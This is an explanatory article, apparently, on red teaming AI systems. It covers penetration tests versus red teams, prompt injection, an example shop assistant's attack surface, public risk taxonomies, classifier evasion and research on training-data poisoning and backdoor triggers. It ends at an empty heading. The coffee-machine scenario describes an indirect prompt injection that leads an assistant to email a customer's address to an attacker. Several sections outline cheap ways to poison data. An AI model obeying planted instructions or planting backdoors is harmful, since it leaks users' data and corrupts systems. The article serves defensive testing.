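# Red teaming AI systems for data poisoning, filter evasion, data leakage and erratic behaviour

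## What a red team does, and what changes when the target is an AI system

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The name dates from US Cold War exercises in the 1960s, in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the defenders. Armies, intelligence agencies and airports use red teaming, though it is now best known from computer security. In the past few years, AI developers and governments have extended it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI red team might try to get a customer-service bot to disclose another customer's records, or to make an email assistant follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a message.

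### Red teams and penetration tests

The security glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group of people authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, so that the organisation can see what a successful attack would do and which defences work. A penetration test is narrower. In the most frequent of the glossary's several definitions of *penetration testing*, assessors try to get around or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. In practice the client names some networks, servers or applications, and the testers look for faults in code or configuration that would let them in. A red team is guided more by a goal than by a list of machines, and it may try to deceive employees as well as attack computers. It usually gives the defenders no warning, because the exercise also tests whether anyone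 notices the attack.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a red-team test that the agency ran for about three months at the request of a critical infrastructure operator. The team first sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran the malicious files, but a technical control unknown to the team stopped the attack. The team then found an old, unpatched service on the public internet, along with a web shell (a program for controlling a server remotely) that earlier security testing had probably left behind. From there it reached a misconfigured file share and collected the passwords and keys on it. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled a Windows domain controller, the machine that decides who may log in to what. The organisation's security staff had reported the unpatched service before the test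 began, but nobody had fixed it.

Single findings are often much simpler than that. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the internet-facing machines of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. The researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. DeepSeek had not hired Wiz to test its systems, but a penetration tester would have reported the fault in the same way, by identifying the machine and the setting that needed to be fixed.

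Security faults are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team. When a model produces something harmful, by contrast, testers often do not know how likely it is to happen again, why it happened, or whether everyone would agree that it was harmful. A team equipped only to find security faults may miss these harms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the general problem with a red team hired by a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the building, but they look suspicious if the team plans to talk its way past the staff.

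### How a language model is trained and used

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. A large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights through training, a procedure that adjusts them automatically, rather than choosing them by hand.

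Pre-training comes first and takes by far the most data. The developer has the network predict each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text fluently but has not been trained to answer questions helpfully or to decline to answer them.

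Fine-tuning is the shorter training that shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on the same kind of prediction, using a much smaller, carefully chosen set of example requests and good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows. As *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it, the model generates its own outputs instead of imitating fixed text, a scoring rule assigns each output a reward, and the training procedure searches for weights that maximise the expected reward. The reward may encode human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The model's behaviour comes out of this search, although people decide what earns a reward.

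Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. For each next token, the model assigns a score to every candidate, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, a step called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes lower-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A token with score z has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates, where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and one scores a point higher, that one has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher-scoring token is drawn every time, at least in theory.

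A model's context is the text it works from. In a chatbot, this includes the conversation so far and, before it, the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions on the bot's purpose, its tone and what to keep confidential. The operator may add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the context before the model answers. In an agent, the model can also call tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The result of each call goes back into the context for the next step, sometimes for hours. The model is thus one part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many systems also have a content filter, which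 blocks disallowed inputs or outputs. Each of these parts gives an attacker a place to insert material or extract information.

### What is different about the target

In DeepSeek's case somebody could point to the faulty setting. No single line of code makes a model refuse one request and grant another, because training spreads that behaviour over the model's weights. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that common software vulnerabilities tend to result from a specific, isolated mistake, whereas a model's failure may go back to particular pieces of training data whose effect shows only much later, in rare situations. Since nobody can yet read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, testers have to learn mostly from its inputs and outputs, as they already do when a vendor ships a program without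 its source code. Most of an AI product is also conventional software, which can have faults unrelated to machine learning. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI video-processing service, they found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, through which an attacker could have reached internal systems by uploading a malicious file. The service's owners updated the tool and isolated it from the network.

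A model can also give different answers to the same input. At ordinary temperatures this randomness is deliberate, but setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove it. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the theory that it should, since the software then always picks the likeliest token. The variation remains because computers round the results when they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order gives a very slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference decides which one is picked, and from that token on the two answers may have little in common. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces most of the variation that users see to this batching, and cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one test suite varied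 by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero.

The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Small changes to the wording raised those figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer. Both models are small and now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. Two replies can also differ only by a comma and both refuse, so distinct wording doesn't always mean distinct behaviour. Still, AI red teams repeat their attempts because they can conclude little from a single failure. Conventional testers face a milder form of the problem with race conditions, which are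 bugs that appear only when two operations happen to run in a certain order.

An attacker can also give an AI system text that acts as an instruction. A similar attack, SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old. Someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the system prompt, question and retrieved document all reach the model as one run of tokens, from which it predicts the next. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores job applications. A candidate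 hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't use the system but leaves the text where the system will read it.

Confusion between data and instructions is therefore an old fault that has reappeared in AI systems. It also underlies buffer overflows, a classic way of taking over programs. Specialists disagree about how well it can be remedied in AI systems. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advises limiting what the system can do once an injection succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, still possible but largely controlled by layers of defence. The two views are closer than they sound, because Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that a designer must assume a model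 with untrusted input can produce any output, which is more or less David C's reason for keeping powerful tools away from it.

Some flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, for over a decade with little progress on a solution, as Sinha and colleagues note. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, seem similarly hard to eliminate. Further training makes them harder to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Developers also cannot recall copies of a model once they have released its weights for download.

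Conventional systems, like AI systems, can have flaws with no general fix. One example is Spectre, a family of vulnerabilities in the way modern processors run instructions ahead of time. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. It is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch the known exploits, make attacks harder and put other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI by reporting the unfixable weakness as a class and treating each concrete way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability that may well have a fix. For example, OpenAI patched one method of extracting training data after researchers disclosed it, although Google later released models with the same weakness.

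### One discipline or two

AI red teaming is at present more or less a separate profession from cyber red teaming, though it may not need to be if AI systems differ from other targets in these ways only by degree. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, using an earlier systematic review that most of them had worked on, and noted which stages of an engagement each paper covered. Every AI paper reported exploiting an AI component. None reported pre-engagement (agreeing on scope and rules with the client), scanning or vulnerability analysis, the stages that normally come before an attack, and none reported exploiting conventional software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component.

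The two zeros are counts of papers, not of engagements. Researchers who publish on AI red teaming usually do so because an attack on a model worked, so it is unsurprising that all 99 papers contain one. A commercial team that scans a client's servers before testing the chatbot has little reason to write an article about it. The comparison is good evidence that researchers in each literature ignore the other, but weaker evidence about what working teams do.

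Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that attackers go for the weakest part of a product, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is not imitating a real adversary. AI red teaming also lacks things that cyber red teaming has, including written rules of engagement, an established procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities to everyone affected, and well-maintained shared tools. Cyber red teaming has absorbed new technology before, including cloud services and internet-connected devices. They also think jailbreak researchers too often pursue a slightly higher success rate without asking whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search.

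Others hold that AI systems are different in kind from software, and that testing them on the model of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast. Some of them propose separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounty schemes with their own rules. In a panel quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Gavin Klondike called AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers safety, ethics and the system's behaviour as well as security.

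Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities. Components that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination, and an engineer with the right controls can build a secure system out of insecure parts, so somebody has to test the whole system. This argument is convincing where there is an attacker, but less so for the cases Klondike has in mind. Sinha and colleagues treat imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, yet a chatbot that gives a harmful answer to a person in distress has failed without any adversary. For such harms, they advise bringing in psychologists and sociologists. A cyber team can do that, but doing so makes it harder to call AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming.

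Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, would broaden the scope of red teaming further. They think that AI red teams spend too much effort on flaws in single models and overlook what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose testing both the model itself and the whole course of a system's development, with teams that mix technical and social expertise. They too draw on cybersecurity, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a red team should take on.

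Microsoft's experience suggests that one team can cover much of this work. Its AI red team grew out of the company's other red-teaming work in 2018 and at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. A growing share of those operations tested for harmful content, including harm to users with no malicious intent, while the team kept testing for data theft and ways to run code on a company's machines. But Microsoft is a very large company that makes many of the products it tests, whereas a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot see the training data or retrain the model.

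## The parts of an AI system that can be attacked

Few organisations control every part of the AI systems they use, and outsiders can often write to the parts an organisation does control. A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can put something in or take something out. A red team can map it by following the data through the system, from the text the model learned from to the logs of its conversations, and asking at each stage who can write data and who can read it.

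Suppose an online shop selling kitchen equipment has a support assistant on its website. The assistant uses a help wiki to answer questions, looks up orders and sends email. The shop downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on old support chats, and runs it on rented servers with a small second model as a content filter. Employees write most of the wiki, but manufacturers also have accounts so they can update the pages on their own products.

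### From the training data to the logs

The model's developer took most of the pre-training data from the internet, so anyone who publishes a web page may have contributed to it. An attacker can publish pages that teach the model a false claim or a hidden behaviour, which is called data poisoning. Models also memorise some passages, so a customer using the chat may be able to extract small pieces of the training data, including personal details. A penetration tester working for the shop would find neither problem, because the training data was never on the shop's machines and every setting there may be correct.

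The shop made its fine-tuning data from 20,000 old support chats. Customers wrote about half the text, without knowing that a model would learn from it. They also rate the assistant's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the shop uses the ratings in the next round of training. People with enough accounts could give a thumbs-up to every reply that grants a late refund, making the next version more likely to grant them. A penetration tester would check who can open the folder that holds the chats, and might find that too many people can, but would not flag the rating button, because customers are supposed to click it.

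The weights arrived as a large file from a public download site. The shop may have downloaded an altered copy that someone uploaded under a similar name, or an intruder may have replaced the file later. An altered file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when the shop's software loads it, which a malware scanner has a good chance of finding. An attacker can also change the weights themselves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning. A malware scanner can't detect it because the attacker has changed only numbers and added no code. The shop can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, with the one the developer published. A match shows that the shop has the developer's file, but not whether the developer's data was clean.

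The assistant retrieves information from the wiki through search software, whose account can open every page, including an internal one on when to offer angry customers a voucher. A customer who asks the right question may get the assistant to disclose a page that the website would never show. A manufacturer, or someone with a manufacturer's stolen password, can add false information to the wiki or text that the model takes for an instruction. A penetration tester would notice a page that strangers can edit, and perhaps the search account's broad rights, but not a manufacturer editing its own page, because the wiki is meant to allow that.

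Many people write to the context indirectly, including anyone who has typed a delivery note that the order lookup returns. The customer sees only the chat, but can often get the model to reveal the rest of the context, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. The software security foundation OWASP (2026) calls this problem hidden context exposure and lists it among the ten main risks to applications built on language models. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover everything in the context and keeping no secrets there. A penetration tester might miss a password in a system prompt even if they would spot it in a configuration file.

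The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but every customer can query it. It may produce something its safeguards should prevent, invent a returns policy, or answer the same question differently from one day to the next. An attacker can also run up the shop's bill with messages that trigger long computations. A penetration tester would normally check whether the server limits the number of requests. According to Invicti, OWASP now also recommends limits on computation and spending, because one crafted request can cost far more than an ordinary one.

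The content filter checks customers' messages and the assistant's replies in the chat. Employees choose the categories it blocks, and an attacker can learn its limits by seeing which messages get through. The filter can fail by allowing a harmful message or by blocking a harmless one, such as a question about how to sharpen a boning knife. A penetration tester can find out whether anyone can reach the model without going through the filter, but would not usually measure how often the filter is wrong.

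The tools let the assistant act. The order lookup returns names, addresses and purchases, and the email tool sends any text the model writes to any address the model supplies. The assistant also keeps notes on returning customers, which the software adds to the context of later chats. Anyone who can influence the context can therefore influence which order the assistant opens, whom it emails and what it writes in its notes. A single false note can affect every later conversation with that customer. A penetration tester would try to fetch another customer's order by calling the lookup directly, but might not try prompting the model to fetch it.

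Finally, the logs hold whole conversations, along with the wiki passages and order records that went into them. Employees read them, and so can strangers if somebody leaves the database open, as DeepSeek did. Penetration testers are well equipped to find an open database, but they are less likely to ask whether the shop uses the logs for fine-tuning. If it does, a customer's message today may affect the model's weights in six months. The program that displays the logs is another weak point. If it automatically loads links in the model's output, the request for a link can carry private data to whoever controls the address, a risk OWASP covers under improper output handling.

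### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the shop tests each part separately and finds no fault. Only authorised people can edit the wiki. The order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and the email tool sends messages only through the shop's own server. When testers ask the model in the chat to pass a customer's details to someone else, it refuses. The filter reliably catches personal data in the replies it checks.

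Then someone with a manufacturer's account adds text to the page on a coffee machine. A customer asks how to descale the machine and when her order will arrive. The assistant retrieves the page, follows the planted text as an instruction (an indirect prompt injection), looks up her order and emails her name and address to the attacker. The wiki accepted an edit from an authorised user, the lookup returned the right customer's order, and the email went through the right server. The filter didn't check the email because the shop had connected it only to the chat. The model had passed its test because the testers had typed all their requests into the chat window and planted none in the wiki.

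The shop could stop this attack with a small change to ordinary software: allowing the email tool to send only to the address on the customer's account. This works even when the model is fooled. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, looked for similar places to stop attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous human oversight. It charted the steps in the attacks and identified the chokepoints, which are the techniques that attackers depend on.

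Testing every combination of parts is impractical, because nine parts make 502 combinations of two or more, even ignoring the order in which data passes through them. A team can instead start from a harm, such as a stranger receiving a customer's address, and trace the routes that lead to it. In the shop, one route runs back from the email tool to the context, and from there to the wiki, the delivery notes and the assistant's memory. Outsiders can write to all of these, directly or through the chat.

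The same parts can also fail together without an attacker. If the model misreads a wiki page and concludes that a broken blender qualifies for a refund, it may email the customer to promise one. In a plain chatbot, the mistake would have stayed in the chat window, where an employee might have corrected it before anyone acted on it.

### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP divide the ground

Three public classifications cover most of these failures. NIST published the final edition of its classification, AI 100-2, in March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as a fraud classifier, from generative AI, such as the shop's assistant, and then sort attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability makes the system slow or unusable, an attack on integrity makes it produce wrong results, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information. For generative AI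 they add misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses. Supply-chain attacks are a separate category. Prompt injection appears in four of the five categories for generative AI because one method can serve several goals.

Vassilev and colleagues also list what an attacker needs for each attack, such as control of some training data or only the ability to send queries. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Anyone who works out which public model the shop's assistant uses is close to a white-box attacker, although the fine-tuning data and system prompt remain hidden. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

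MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' *tactics*, which are their goals at each stage of an attack, and their *techniques*, which are the methods they use (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). Its case studies describe real attacks in these terms. The catalogue is growing fast. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques for September 2025, and Vectra AI gives 84 for November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reports that a joint project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which helps a team with only two weeks decide what to try first. The grade "feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

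OWASP ranks risks for the people who build and defend applications. Its 2026 list puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires). Supply-chain faults, poisoning, runaway resource consumption and misinformation come next. The last three are hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the numerical indexes used to search documents, and improper output handling. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers agents.

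Practitioners' votes accounted for three-quarters of the ranking. The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that the two sources differed sharply in places. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, and misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if victims did not report injections to databases designed for software flaws. The misinformation result is harder to explain, since practitioners had ranked misinformation near the bottom.

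The classifications disagree most clearly about misinformation. AI 100-2 excludes failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy, and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security taxonomies, so it covers neither an invented returns policy nor an unpatched wiki server. ATLAS is also a catalogue of what adversaries do. OWASP counts the invented policy as a risk whether or not anyone provoked it, and some of its other entries, such as improper output handling, are largely about conventional software.

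NIST, OWASP and ATLAS would also describe the coffee-machine attack differently. In NIST's terms it is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. On OWASP's list it involves at least prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure of sensitive information. In ATLAS it would be a sequence of techniques. The ATLAS description is the most useful for planning a test because it preserves the order of events. OWASP's points most directly to what the shop should change. An appendix to the OWASP list matches its entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not NIST AI 100-2, so a team that reports in both OWASP's terms and those of AI 100-2 has to match the terms itself.

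### Fooling or copying a classifier

OWASP's list is for applications built on language models, so a team that used only that list could overlook the shop's two predictive models. One scores new orders for fraud, and the other examines photos of goods that customers say arrived broken. An evasion attack gives such a classifier an adversarial example. For a photo x, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where f is the classifier and t is the label the attacker wants.

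Tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output because their effects add up across many pixels. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight, add up the results and report "broken" if the total is above zero. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total, and the weights average 0.01 in size, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. A person would hardly see the difference. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to shift each pixel. An attacker who can only send queries can estimate this, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries according to Vassilev and colleagues.

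Criminals often use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition steps, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. Attackers trying to fool a fraud classifier face another limit, because the altered order must still be valid and the goods must still reach them.

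The most promising defences include adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many other defences have failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 in a single paper. A test that uses only well-known attacks may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

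An attacker can also copy a model through its interface, which is known as model extraction. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains another model to imitate them. The shop would lose little if someone copied its assistant, since the original weights are public. A copy of the fraud classifier would matter more, because a thief could test altered orders on it without the shop noticing. Researchers trained an imitation of the email filter made by Proofpoint, a security company, and used what they learned to evade the real one.

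The three classifications put model extraction in different categories. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a privacy attack. One entry in ATLAS data from 2025, reproduced by the threat-sharing project MISP, describes it as preparation for further attacks. OWASP dropped model theft as a separate entry in 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP now mentions copying under runaway consumption. Copying the shop's fraud classifier fits all three descriptions. To test for extraction, the shop can check how many queries one person can make and whether the interface returns exact scores, which reveal more than a yes or no.

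### Tests for the shop's assistant

The table gives a test for each part of the assistant, for the two classifiers and for the system as a whole.

| Part | Possible failure | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | False claims, hidden behaviour, memorised personal data | Review of the developer's documentation; checks for memorised text and unexplained changes in behaviour |
| Fine-tuning data and ratings | Customers push the next version towards late refunds; old chats reappear in replies | Tracing of who can contribute; the same requests put to the old and new versions; a search of replies for text from old chats |
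| Downloaded weights | Malicious code in the file; altered weights | Malware scan; comparison of hashes; tests of the model's behaviour |
| Help wiki | Planted instructions, false information, disclosure of internal pages | Harmless test text added from a manufacturer's account; questions about internal pages from a customer's account |
| Context | Disclosure of secrets or of another customer's data | Inspection of the assembled text; attempts to extract it through the chat |
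| Model | Disallowed, invented or inconsistent answers; excessive cost | Repeated requests in varied wording; measurement of the cost per request |
| Content filter | Harmful text passes; harmless questions blocked | Both error rates on labelled examples; a check that the filter covers email as well as chat |
| Tools and memory | Wrong order opened, email sent to a stranger, false notes kept | Attempts made directly and through the model; a check of stored notes in later chats |
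| Logs | Exposed conversations; unsafe display; customers' text reaching the training data | Conventional access test; test of the display program; tracing of where the logs go |
| Fraud and photo classifiers | Altered orders or photos accepted; model copied | Simple and purpose-built evasion attempts; a check of query limits and returned scores |
| Whole system | Parts that pass alone combine to cause harm | Text planted wherever outsiders can write, followed through to emails, stored notes and order records |

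## How poisoned training data changes a model

Training adjusts a model's weights in the same way for every document, whoever wrote it. Suppose a few hundred documents in an enormous training set contain an odd phrase followed by gibberish. At the first of these documents, the model wrongly predicts sensible text after the phrase, so the training algorithm shifts the weights to make gibberish a little more likely there. Every later poisoned document strengthens this effect. Clean documents hardly ever contain the phrase, so they do little to reverse it. Eventually the model writes gibberish after the phrase and normal text everywhere else. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger.

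Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the poisoned model with the original on eight standard tests, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. At first the poisoned model also reacted to some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text removed most of these reactions, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

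### Damage, bias and backdoors

Poisoning can also make a model worse overall. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in their data, one on clean text and the other on text in which they had corrupted a fraction ε. They measured each model's perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of the text's N tokens, and lower is better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, as if it were guessing among 50 equally likely tokens.

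The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halving the corrupted share would halve the damage if a = 1 and cut it to a quarter if a = 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε. Their fitted values were not whole numbers, perhaps because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, though for language models they offer this only as a hypothesis. Either way, the damage depends on the share of corrupted text, so a saboteur needs more of it to do the same damage as training sets grow.

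A subtler attacker may want to bias a model on one subject without changing its behaviour on others. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then tested which company each model favoured in new statements. The largest model favoured the chosen company 52.5% of the time when trained on clean text, 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, and 63.7% even when it made up only 0.001%.

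Most of this bias disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The test used 20 pairs for each of three rivalries, so that gap is one or two answers. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias. A backdoor might last longer, because clean fine-tuning data may discuss aircraft but is unlikely to contain the trigger.

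### Who can alter the data

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined how practical it was to poison pre-training data through the public web. By their estimate, which Souly and colleagues cite, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set. Carlini and colleagues also looked at image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, some on expired domains. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could have bought enough of those domains for about $60 to poison 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

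Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets and usually private, but developers often hire outside contractors to write them, and an attacker could be one of those contractors. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this kind of attack much less than that of web poisoning. Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback, such as ratings. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker who poisons the human ratings used in training can install a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

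An attacker can also poison an open-weight model and share it. People who download the model get the backdoor even if their own data contains no poisoned documents. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

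### Why the number of documents matters

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues later used. Since larger models train on more text, they seemed harder to poison.

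Souly and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

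The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it changed little even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

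Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the standard 12 billion used for the 600-million-parameter model. The extra dilution didn't protect the larger models, possibly because they learn more from each example.

In an experiment that took less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches, the groups of samples used for each update of the weights, which suggests that the number of updates matters too. When whole batches consisted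 of poison, the attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples at 1,024 per batch. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread, and isn't always 250.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One curve they fitted gives the success rate as 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, that hundredfold increase raises the number needed by only three or four, whatever success rate the attacker wants. Other formulas might fit the results about as well, but any that did would also have to give only a small increase over this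 range.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. After 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the model learned to switch to German in over 80% of triggered cases, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, made a much larger difference than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

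A few dozen poisoned examples is a worryingly small number next to the kitchen shop's 20,000 old support chats. But in these experiments the attacker wrote both the questions and the answers, whereas the shop's customers write only their own messages. An employee or contractor who writes replies, and can also pose as a customer, is closer to the attacker Souly and colleagues had in mind.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

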